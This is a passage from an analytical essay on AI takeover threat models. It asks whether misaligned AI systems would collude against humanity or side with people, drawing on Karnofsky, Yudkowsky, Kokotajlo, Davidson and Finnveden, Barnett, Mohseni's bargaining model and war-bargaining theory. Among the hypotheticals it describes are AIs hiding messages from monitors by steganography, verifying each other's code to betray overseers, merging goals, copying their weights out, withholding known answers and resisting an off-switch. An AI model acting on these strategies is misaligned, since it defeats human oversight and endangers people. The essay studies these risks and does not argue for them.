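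| *AI 2027*, race ending | Rival AIs can make a deal | Low, since two states race | Weaker | Weaker if the states stop racing |
| Bales | Conditional | Enough to retaliate | People may find AI allies | Force is more tempting if people are divided |

Critics who say that takeover arguments pit united AIs against an imaginary "humanity" are therefore right about some of them and wrong about others. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs acting together, so evidence that they would not do so counts strongly against it. Evidence that people are divided doesn't help the critics, because AIs that could beat everyone combined could normally beat a divided humanity more easily. (An exception is a humanity that has united by placing all its institutions under one AI system, which would give an attacker a single target.)

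How much AI unity matters depends on how many systems a takeover needs and whether they decide independently. Suppose a takeover needs ten AIs and each has an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is 80%. Doubts about unity therefore weaken an argument about a population of copies much less than one about AIs from ten rival laboratories.

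These doubts don't affect Bostrom's argument or that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Rejecting either argument requires denying that a single system would get far enough ahead, or that it would use its lead against people. *The polarity problem* suggests that worlds with several powerful AIs tend to be safer than worlds with one, which gives people a reason to prevent such a lead. But Christiano's scenario shows that several AIs can also do terrible harm without agreeing on anything. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also concedes that systems of many actors suffer coordination failures and that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

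### Where human division does hidden work

Human division usually matters most before any contest between people and AI begins, because it helps explain why people would build and deploy dangerous systems. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, Karnofsky's sequel, assumes that AI projects race forward without specific attempts to prevent the problems it describes. Karnofsky says later posts will relax this assumption, but it means his argument about AI motives starts from a claim about how people will behave.

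Carlsmith's report at first treats the people who decide whether to deploy a system as unified, for simplicity, and then examines what happens when they aren't. A developer who takes a risk gets the profit or prestige, while everyone shares the danger. If one developer cuts back on safety to get ahead, others may do the same to keep up, which puts more pressure on the first. The risk also grows with the number of developers. If 20 of them each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The figure would be lower if their chances were correlated, as they would be if alignment were easy for everyone or hard for everyone.

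Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with a thought experiment in which scientists keep genetically engineered chimpanzees, much cleverer than people, in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, somebody would want their help to design a vaccine in a pandemic or win a senate race, and those who refused to use them would fall behind. A single decision-maker would also be tempted by the vaccine, but wouldn't have to worry about losing to a rival.

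States may also race to build advanced AI because they expect the winner to dominate the rest. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that this strategy may be fundamentally flawed, since advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals. If they do, the winning state's own system might defeat it.

Human division can also keep people from responding to "warning shots", early cases in which a fairly weak AI seeks power and people stop it. Carlsmith gives three reasons why such cases might not be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour they can see without changing the system's goals. More capable systems might get better at avoiding detection, which would make the problem appear solved. And some developers might carry on because they doubt the danger or want the rewards. Only the last reason involves disunity, so even a single world government could fail to heed the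 warnings.

Carlsmith compares the last problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remain a problem. But nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and countries have refrained from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. Carlsmith thinks a frightening enough AI failure could prompt a globally coordinated response that would seem impossible beforehand.

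Karnofsky is less hopeful about warnings because revolutions can start suddenly. Rebels often wait until they can win together, and AI systems might do the same. One reader replied that people could also switch quickly from not fighting to fighting, since a takeover would be bad for nearly all of them. But people would first have to agree that a takeover had begun. In the 2026 variant of *AI 2027*, even the experts who had examined Agent-4 disagreed about what they had found.

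## Whether AI systems would ally with each other or with people

Karnofsky stipulates that AI systems would act together against people, and in *AI 2027* rival superintelligences make a deal and keep it. But a misaligned AI that wanted power could also look for human partners, since people own the computers, factories and weapons. Its choice would depend on whom it could make a deal with, who would keep the deal, and what each could offer.

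### How AI systems might coordinate

The simplest mechanism is copying, since anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can run as many copies as their hardware allows. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers will have strong incentives to copy any artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and to let the copies share what they learn. The essay compares this with how humans came to dominate chimpanzees, which took millions of people learning from one another because no single human was clever enough to take over the world.

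Copies could also avoid many of the problems of a large organisation, where some staff shirk, others are paid to check on them, and departments fight over budgets. The computer engineer Wei Dai expects copies of a single AGI to run much larger parts of the economy than any company does now. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) points out that this would work even if every copy served the same person. In that case the AIs' coordination would make one human extremely powerful, and the AIs would not form a side of their own.

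Two copies of a model may not share a goal, even though they have the same weights. They do if the goal is for the world to be a certain way, but they may compete if each copy's goal is a high score on its own task.

AI systems can also exchange messages much faster than people can. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that parties who talk constantly can object, trade and adjust the terms many times before an outsider gets one hearing, so the terms come to suit them. Ruthenis imagines a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations against each other. The nations hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, but their envoys meet often and understand each other's hints. Before the tribe's next meeting, the nation it chose as a partner has already used the tribe's offer to win small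 concessions, and the rival nation has made a better offer.

If people monitored the AIs' messages, the AIs might hide their meaning in slightly odd phrasing or programming style, a technique called steganography. People could reward an AI for reporting hidden messages, but Ruthenis asks how they would stop the first hidden message from containing a convincing argument for changing sides.

Two AIs plotting against their overseers need more than talk to trust each other, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both gain if both stay loyal to the plot, but each may do better by betraying the other. They might solve this by reading each other's code to check that the other will keep its word. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, gives an example in which people ask one AI to check the microscopic machines that another has designed. The designer secretly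 wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. The checker verifies this commitment and approves a design that will kill us. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this superintelligence will divide the universe between them.

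Superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, might even be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. Ruthenis argues that better reasoners converge on the same methods, so each could predict the others from its own reasoning. Two close friends questioned separately might invent the same alibi in a similar way. Each system would know that if it decided to betray the rest, they would all decide the same. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms. The systems would have to agree about when one's decision reveals another's, and a system that wrongly assumed the others would decide as it did would expose itself to betrayal.

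The most complete form of coordination is merging, which *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) presents as one way AIs could cooperate more cheaply and on a larger scale than people. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. If two systems have the functions *U*ₐ and *U*ᵦ, they could create a single agent that maximises

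U = wUₐ + (1 − w)Uᵦ

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the first system's aims count. They would then hand over all their resources to this agent, and neither would have to trust the other afterwards.

Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nothing binds A to the result, it can lose the roll and attack anyway, which raises its chance of conquest to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%, so B has good reason to refuse. Agents that merged into one would avoid this problem because no separate party would remain to break the agreement.

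Merging would also be difficult because today's language models contain no explicit utility function, and any aims they have are spread across billions of weights. Two systems would have to agree on *w*, the relative weight of their aims, and each might try to rig their joint successor in its own favour while building it. The successor might also neglect one system's aims if the other's were much easier to satisfy.

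Dai adds that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with an AI that doesn't. Making AI systems easy to correct would therefore remove one way for them to conspire, but it could also put them at a disadvantage against systems that had merged.

### What fails between rival owners

Most of these mechanisms are much weaker when the AIs belong to different companies or states.

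| Mechanism | Within one developer | Between rival owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared weights** | Every copy has them | Absent, though similar training may produce similar aims |
| **Fast communication** | Routine, on channels the developer can monitor | Only where owners connect their systems, or through hidden messages |
| **Reading code** | Possible if the AIs can get at the weights | Fails unless somebody steals, leaks or publishes the weights |
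| **Predicting by shared reasoning** | Easiest for copies in similar situations | Requires very advanced reasoners who think alike |
| **Merging** | Hardly necessary for copies with the same aims | Requires access to both systems and control of the hardware |

Companies guard their models' weights closely, so an AI may be unable to inspect a rival's. Even if it could, it would have to work out the rival's intentions from billions of numbers. Sceptics of AI conspiracies point out that any technique for doing this would also help people, since a company could use it on its own model's weights to look for a plot. AIs that can easily prove their intentions to each other may therefore be easier to oversee.

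Ruthenis answers that the AIs might work out the technique first and keep it to themselves, or give people a false version that they couldn't recognise as false. That could happen, but it would require the AIs to have a large lead over people in the science that people most want their help with.

Separate ownership may also protect people less than it appears to. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted a critique of the AI 2027 scenario by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. One commenter on the post argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data, and added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

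*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) argues that training agents to work together also teaches them to collude, because wanted and unwanted cooperation have much the same structure. Developers train agents this way for programming jobs that are too large for one agent. A reader objects that collusion is a secret agreement, and that developers could train their systems not to make any. The post also distinguishes the ability to collude from the inclination to do so. An agent that has learned to help its teammates may be able to conspire with a rival company's agent, but it won't necessarily regard that agent as a teammate.

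### What people can bring to a deal

People can make agreements with strangers without reading their minds. A supplier will ship goods to a company it has never dealt with because a court can make the company pay. Reputation also helps, since a government that has repaid its debts for a century would lose a great deal by defaulting. Institutions also outlast the individuals who make promises on their behalf, so a pension scheme can pay people its founders never met.

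To join this arrangement, AI systems would need a legal way to hold property and complain of a breach, or a trustee to do both for them. People would have to create these protections and persuade the AIs that the next government wouldn't abolish them.

People have a further advantage because they own the machines. Owners decide which systems to run and what to connect them to, and they can retrain or delete a system they distrust. This makes it harder for AIs to rely on each other's promises. An AI may sincerely agree to join a plot next year, but by then its owner may have changed its goals or replaced it.

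People's power over AI systems also makes them less trustworthy as partners. An owner who promises an AI a reward for informing on a plot can delete that AI the next day. Developers also test models in invented situations, so a model could reasonably suspect that an offer is another test. To make their offers believable, people would have to limit their power, for instance by letting an independent body hold the reward.

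### Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences and Hanson's doubts

Item 34 of *AGI Ruin* describes a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals. Yudkowsky predicts that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He calls this a natural and obvious equilibrium, meaning roughly that no party could do better by changing its own behaviour. He argues that people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they cannot take part in the agreements that superintelligences make.

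People would be left out of any agreement between AIs that depended on reading code, but many agreements don't depend on this. The police can buy information from a criminal whose mind they don't understand, as long as they can check the information before they pay. Showing that one arrangement is stable also doesn't rule out other stable ones. Nineteen of the AIs might side with people against the twentieth, at least for a while. Item 34 also starts with 20 superintelligences already in place, so we can learn little from it about weaker systems that people might still be able to check and bargain with.

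The economist Robin Hanson finds it implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects that many competing suppliers would sell AI systems with similar abilities, and that these systems would improve gradually and replace people one task at a time. Competition would then limit the harm AIs could do, much as armies now restrain one another and workers can leave an employer who mistreats them. Even if AIs were smarter than people, they would still face competition from other AIs, and people would have AIs to advise them.

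Hanson also thinks we already know how to deal with a loss of control. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm might refuse to obey the investors, but human managers sometimes do this too. He sees no more reason to worry about other people losing control of their firms or armies to AI than to human plotters. Where an AI could hurt bystanders, such as by crashing a plane, its owner's liability insurance could pay for the damage.

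This argument is convincing for failures that stay local. An insurer can pay for one crashed plane, but it couldn't pay for a coup by AI systems in thousands of firms, and there might be no court left to hear the claims. And competition among AIs protects people only if the AIs keep competing when they could take power together. Hanson's examples show why competition is useful but give no evidence that it would continue in that situation.

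### Kokotajlo's reply and the island of Atlantis

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that AIs wouldn't have to merge to act together. He thinks that even if they could coordinate only as well as humans do, they would more likely than not join in a coup once it had a high chance of success. He points out that European empires divided up other continents even though they fought one another.

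Kokotajlo then asks what would happen if people did find allies. If every AI but one joined with people and defeated the one left out, the winners would eventually have to decide whom to exclude next. People would contribute less to the alliance as the AIs grew more powerful. They would also be a burden, because an AI with human allies has to avoid killing them in its attacks. An AI might also win human support more easily with lies than with honest promises. Kokotajlo expects each AI faction to start with some human dupes and to dispose of them once the AIs have settled matters among themselves.

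This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a permanent balance among AIs. But the other AIs may outgrow the weakest AI in the alliance too. If it foresees this, it has a reason to want rules that protect weak members, and people might benefit from those rules. The alliance also would not have to last forever if an AI helped people expose its rivals before the next exclusion, because people might then learn enough to retrain the rivals or shut them down.

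Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against us. Kokotajlo had compared people with horses, which lost out partly because they coordinated so badly. Hanson pointed out that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AIs start out inside human firms and work for separate owners who are often rivals.

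To show that this wouldn't be enough protection, Kokotajlo invented an island called Atlantis. In 1500, European explorers find an empire there with the technology of ancient Greece and huge deposits of coal, oil and gold. Cliffs surround the island, so nobody can land an army without permission. The Atlanteans trade with the Europeans, buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. But their religion forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. They are allowed to use a gun but not to know how it works. This rule represents people's inability to keep up with AI research however hard they try.

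By 1800, Europeans on the island outnumber Atlanteans 100 to one. They do nearly all the work, including management and research, and are much better with weapons. Although each step was gradual and the Europeans arrived as servants on terms the Atlanteans chose, Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would remain in control. He thinks that in 1500 they should have feared losing their power or their lives well before 1800.

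The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are safe because change is gradual and AIs start out as servants. It is much weaker evidence that AIs would unite against people. The Europeans on the island could presumably talk freely with each other, and they had a common origin that set them apart from the Atlanteans. AI systems might have neither advantage. The Atlanteans also couldn't inspect a servant's brain, retrain it, or test a thousand copies of him before hiring one. People would be in a better position than the Atlanteans if they kept those powers over AI systems and used them well, but the comparison would be closer if they lost them or stopped using them.

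Kokotajlo also accepts that developers might design AIs that don't coordinate even when doing so would benefit those AIs, for example by training them to betray one another. He doesn't expect this to happen by default.

### Could one AI inform on the others?

In July 2025, the AI researchers Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden debated in the comments on Kokotajlo's repost whether misaligned AIs would collude with each other. Finnveden had suggested that AIs with entirely different development histories might all be misaligned and might collude to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with some group of people. He argued that if even one misaligned faction sided with people, it could inform on all the others, and that people could openly offer it a deal.

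Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than people, were in use everywhere and sought large amounts of resources. He expects the AIs to find a way to communicate, and he thinks people are unlikely to credibly offer a large share of all future resources. He also thinks that once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which factions were misaligned or which technical proposals would really leave people in charge.

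Davidson replied that AIs would at best be as good at communicating with each other as with people. This seems too optimistic, since two AIs could exchange thousands of messages while a person read one.

Davidson's argument about credibility is stronger. People can make offers through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover can't use those institutions, and because they are openly preparing to lie and break the law, each has reason to doubt the others' promises. Davidson compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after destroying the rule of law.

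Finnveden expects the AIs to try to ensure that each of them keeps some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. Each might control part of the world's weapons or power supply, for example. He says a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely to him if somebody showed that such an arrangement would be very difficult to achieve.

They also disagreed about the size of the offer. Davidson pointed out that an AI might value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI might be content with a small share. Finnveden agreed, which is why he had specified AIs that wanted large amounts of resources. Another commenter suggested that one of three AIs might take people's side in return for 80% of everything, since it would get only about a third from a plot. Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would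 betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. This objection is strong against a deal in which the AI promises future obedience, but weaker against one in which it gives information first and people reward it afterwards.

Even if people could prevent a takeover by making credible offers of large shares, Finnveden thinks it less than 50% likely that they would. In his view, AIs might bungle their deals too, but developers would keep making them smarter until they stopped bungling them. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals while people might not, but added that a few people could make an offer without the agreement of all humanity. Finnveden replied that a few people could hardly give an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to revoke. A large offer would probably need a government's backing, although an AI with modest wants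 might accept a large sum in bitcoin.

If an AI did accept and accused the others, Davidson imagined that it could offer evidence people would understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy its weights out of the company, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. Finnveden worried about facts that people cannot check, and about arguments so tangled that nobody could find the flaw. These could defeat methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Davidson accepted that the plotters might choose only schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but this would limit their options.

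An AI that informs truthfully also has to be more believable than one that lies. A misaligned AI could accuse an honest rival to get it shut down, and rewards for accusations would give it more reason to do so. People should therefore reward only evidence they can confirm independently. This would make the scheme safer but exclude the cases Finnveden worries about most.

People would also have to agree about what the evidence showed. In a separate exchange with Davidson under the same post, Kokotajlo predicted that some employees of an AI company would conclude that its AI was evil but would fail to persuade enough of their colleagues. Finnveden thought that the company could have a substantial effect on its AIs if all of its staff agreed. Human disunity could make even an honest informer with good evidence useless.

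### Barnett's case against a natural coalition

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, doubts that a war would divide neatly into people and AIs. Dung claims in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that AIs with a wide range of misaligned goals would try to disempower humanity because doing so would help them achieve those goals. Barnett objects that different goals don't usually lead to war. Simple economic models often assume that people, firms and countries care nothing for strangers, yet still predict that rational parties will mostly trade, because war is costly and risky.

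Dung replied that a unified and sufficiently powerful agent that didn't care about people at all would plausibly try to take control of them. If the agent weren't unified, or cared somewhat about people, Dung thought the outcome would be hard to predict. So coordination matters to Dung's argument too.

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than people can. But he expects them to want stable laws, since they will own property and have other AIs to fear. If they confiscated everything people owned, they would weaken the rules that protected their own wealth. Well-functioning societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs become obsolete too, so today's leading model might want to protect the old and unproductive. And the weaker people become, the less reason AIs have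 to attack them, just as a billionaire doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker who poses no threat.

The comparison with pensioners is less reassuring than it seems, because most young people expect to be old one day but no AI expects to become human. A rule that protected only AIs' property might give obsolete AIs all the security they wanted. Dai argues that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason to preserve ours. One critic of Barnett also noted that societies have often killed or dispossessed groups that consumed much and produced little, such as landlords after communist revolutions. People couldn't be sure that AIs that had agreed to peace wouldn't do the same once they were stronger.

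Barnett's argument is stronger against a sudden, violent and united attack than against takeover in general. AIs that obeyed every law might still become so rich as to gain lasting control, even if nobody lost a house or a pension. Barnett also worries about wars between AIs, which could kill a great many people even if neither side was fighting humanity.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposed a different dividing line, between AIs that were partly aligned with people and those that weren't. The partly aligned AIs would have something in common and might form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War. The remaining AIs would then form a coalition out of necessity. Even a few powerful, partly aligned AIs would give people allies they didn't need to bribe, but Ruthenis's scenario doesn't assume there would be any.

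### When an AI would do better with other AIs

Consider one misaligned AI that has to choose between joining a plot and reporting it. If a failed plot or a broken promise is worth nothing to the AI, it does better to join when

p × k × v(s) > m × v(h)

Here *p* is the chance that the plot succeeds, and *k* is the chance that the other AIs then honour the agreement. The AI's share under the agreement is *s*, the share people offer it for informing on the plot is *h*, and the chance that they deliver it is *m*. The function *v* measures how much the AI values each share.

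Suppose 20 AIs would divide everything equally, so *s* is 5%, while people offer 1%. Let *p* be 0.5, *k* 0.8 and *m* 0.6. An AI that values 5% five times as much as 1% joins the plot, because 0.4 × 5 = 2 is more than 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An AI that would be almost as happy with 1% as with 5% informs on the others, because the comparison is then roughly 0.4 against 0.6. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Davidson and Finnveden paid so much attention to diminishing returns.

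Deals among AIs would consistently prevail over deals with people only if several things were true at once. The AIs would have to find one another and agree on terms without being caught. They would need better grounds for trusting each other than for trusting people. If they had rival owners, that would probably mean reading stolen weights, merging, or arranging for each to keep some power afterwards. Nearly all of those who knew of the plot would have to want more than people were willing to offer, since one informer with good evidence might be enough to expose it. Otherwise, the plot would have to be likely to succeed even after somebody reported it, because people couldn't understand the report, couldn't agree on it, or no longer had the power to act.

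AIs that are only slightly more capable than people and belong to competing companies would find these conditions hard to meet. Copies of one model, or superintelligences that already run most of the economy, would meet them much more easily. As AIs improve, the plot becomes more likely to succeed and people become worse at judging accusations, so an offer that would have persuaded an AI to inform in the early years might later be too small. Unless people have set up a credible way to make and honor such offers by then, a potential informer may never receive one.

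## Bargaining models in which people are divided

An AI choosing between human and AI partners has to consider what each could contribute as well as whether it would keep its word. An ally is most valuable when it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is based on this idea. If the players join a coalition one at a time, exactly one of them turns it from losing to winning. A player's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that player does so.

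### An illustration with 19 units of power

Suppose the world contains 19 units of power and any coalition with at least 10 gets its way. At an early stage, people hold 10 units and a united AI bloc holds 9. If people are united, they win without any help, so their index is 1 and the AIs' index is 0, even though the two sides are almost equally strong.

Suppose people split into blocs of 6 and 4. No bloc can win alone, but any two of the three can. The second bloc to join therefore always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each bloc comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. The AIs have no more power than before, but their influence has risen from zero to equal that of either human bloc.

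At a later stage, three AI factions hold 6, 4 and 4 units, and people hold 5. If the AIs unite, they have 14 units, and people have an index of zero whether or not they unite. If the factions compete, the largest can win with any one partner, and the other three players can beat it only if they all join together. People have an index of one sixth in this case if they are united. If they split into blocs of 3 and 2, each bloc makes the difference in 8 of the 120 possible orders, so their combined index is two fifteenths.

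| Stage | AIs | People's index if united | People's total index if split | Cost of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | United | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Late | Three factions | 1/6 | 2/15 | 1/30 |
| Late | United | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, division among people reduces their influence most while they are still the stronger side, because by the late stage they have little influence left to lose. But the reason to unite is least obvious while they are still ahead.

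How much people lose by splitting depends on the numbers. If they split late into blocs of 4 and 1, they would lose nothing, because the larger bloc would keep the whole sixth. The index also treats every order as equally likely, so it doesn't account for who would rather work with whom. If the two human blocs at the early stage would always choose each other over the AIs, their split does no harm. If they refuse to work together, nobody can win without the AIs.

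### What a bargain guarantees

The index measures who can help to win, but not how well off anyone is afterwards. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) addresses this with a bargaining model. Mohseni challenges the hope that mutual need will keep people and AI on good terms, whatever the AI cares about.

The model depends on the distinction between how well off people were before AI and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The two can differ because an AI that has no deal with people might fight them or outbid them for land and energy. A bargain guarantees people only their disagreement point, so they could be right to accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than if AI had never existed.

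In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. If people get the share *x*, their payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything (*x* = 1) and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, *s* is 5, and people reach the same payoff when 5*x* = 1. They then need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before.

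Whether an AI that cares nothing for people would leave them this much depends on its independence, *θ*. This is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them. If the AI's capability is *κ*, it can produce *θκ* by taking all the resources and working alone, or (1 − *x*)*κ* by giving people the share *x* and getting their help. It gains from a deal only if

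(1 − x)κ > θκ, which means x < 1 − θ

People need more than 0.2 to be better off than before, so exchange alone can protect them only while the AI's independence is below 0.8. This assumes that a fifth of all resources is enough to sustain the workers and institutions the AI relies on. Capability cancels out of the condition, so a more capable AI doesn't weaken this protection unless it also needs people less.

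Suppose the AI's independence is 0.7. It would give people up to 0.3 for their help, and a share of 0.25 would raise their payoff to 0.71. If its independence is 0.9, it would give them at most 0.1, for a payoff of 0.39. If a breakdown in talks would leave people with half their old welfare, their disagreement payoff is 0.32, so they would do better to accept the offer.

Exchange may fail to protect people even when the AI still needs them. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power has to offer people only enough to keep them working and to stop them from walking away. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62% of them, some deal could leave both parties better off even if the AI did not care about people, but the bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities.

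People have a second kind of leverage if they can impose a loss on the AI when bargaining breaks down. This leverage depends on the size of the loss relative to what the AI could produce. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they can threaten an AI that produces 100 with a 30% loss, but one that produces 1,000 with only a 3% loss. In the five-fold example, a fully independent AI that doesn't care about people would leave them as well off as before only if they could threaten at least a fifth of its output.

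### When people need the AI to care

Once people have neither kind of leverage, only the AI's alignment can keep them as well off as before. In the model, alignment is the weight *α*, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff rather than on its own output. For a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, the weight has to exceed

α* = κ / (κ + s/e)

In the five-fold example, *s*/*e* is about 1.84. The AI needs an alignment of about 0.84 if its capability is 10, and 0.998 if its capability is 1,000, because a more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people. These figures mean little by themselves, since they depend on the units of the two payoffs. The more general claim is that the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows.

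That claim assumes the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the value it puts on extra resources keeps growing relative to the value people get from them. If resources became more productive in human hands as fast as the AI became more capable, the required alignment would level off below 1. An AI with limited goals might also leave people alone, and then they would lose nothing without a deal. Mohseni accepts both points. The paper also assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. People might keep their leverage indefinitely if new tasks for them kept appearing.

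### How suppliers bid each other down

Mohseni first models humanity as one party, then supposes that two or more identical human groups can each supply something the AI depends on. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI, which doesn't care about any of them, makes a deal with whichever asks for the least. The other groups get their disagreement payoff.

Suppose two countries make equally good chips, and each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would get 0.32 without a deal. If the first asks for 0.6, the second does better to ask for 0.55 than to lose the sale. The first then has reason to ask for 0.5, and this continues until neither can safely ask for more than 0.32. Even if the AI can't run without these chips, it doesn't have to pay either country enough to make up for what that country has lost. If the countries' disagreement payoffs differed, the seller would get at most the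 second-lowest of them, which is still less than it had before AI.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, something the AI needs and cannot get elsewhere. The two countries would have one if they sold their chips jointly. But if a single country or company controls the chokepoint, it may protect its own position without protecting anybody else's.

Mohseni calculates an example in which an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is only half independent. Much of this gap arises because the example assumes that the other 95% have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from a conflict. If they matched the elite on both, they would need no alignment when the AI is half independent.

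Competition among AIs, by contrast, raises the human share. If several AIs bid for people's help and people can work with only one of them, the bidding can push the human share up to 1 − *θ*, the full value of that help. With an independence of 0.7, people would get 0.3. This is a good reason to want rival AIs, but the rivalry won't help people for long if AIs come to need them less. At an independence of 0.95, people would get at most 0.05, however many AIs bid. Copies of one model might also bid as a single party.

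The result for human suppliers assumes that either country could meet all of the AI's needs. If the AI needed more chips than one country could make, it would have to buy from both, and neither would have to accept the minimum. Suppliers who deal with the AI year after year might also learn to keep prices up without a formal agreement. The result is alarming only because a country without a deal ends up worse off than it was before AI. If the AI left that country alone, competition would deprive the suppliers of their gains from trade, but they would keep what they had before.

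### Promises from a growing power

Even a deal that would benefit both parties can fail if one of them is becoming stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why rational states might fight even though war destroys some of what they are fighting over. They may disagree about who would win, often because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would prefer some bargain to war but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

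In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for them than war. But suppose people think they have a 70% chance of winning, while the AIs put their own chance at 60%. People will then demand at least 56% and the AIs at least 48%, which adds up to more than 100%.

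Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely, because nobody has fought a war of this kind before and it is hard to estimate the chance of victory from a score on a test of AI ability. Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI they found to be highly capable, even an aligned AI might have reason to hide what it can do.

The commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides agree about their chances of winning. Suppose there are two rounds, each with one unit of resources to divide. A war in the first round destroys 20% of the resources in both rounds, and the winner keeps the rest. People have a 90% chance of winning in the first round but only a 10% chance in the second. If they fight in the first round, they can expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 units.

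If people keep the peace, the AIs could let them have the whole of the first unit. But the AIs could get 0.72 by fighting in the second round, so they would leave people no more than 0.28. People would get at most 1.28 in total, which is less than they expect from war, so they attack. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave people 0.75 in each round, because people would then get 1.5 and the AIs would get 0.5 rather than the 0.16 the AIs can expect from war. But the AIs would have no reason to keep this deal in the second round. If people's chance of winning were going to fall only to 60%, they could count on at least 0.48 in the second round, and a peaceful bargain would be possible.

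Powell (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power also cause two other kinds of commitment problem. One arises when attacking first gives an advantage, and the other when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war.

Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a bargain over an off-switch. Accepting one would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, just as letting AIs improve themselves would weaken people. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would address the shift in power directly. Mohseni suggests making AIs commit to future terms while people can still stop their development, though the AIs might later outwit whoever enforces those terms.

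### Trade and rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider another way to make peace credible. They start from a game in which "humans" and "AIs" each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both do, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

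A treaty between the two sides wouldn't solve this problem, because no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke the treaty by destroying the other. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right makes AIs better off only by making people worse off, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it once it became inconvenient.

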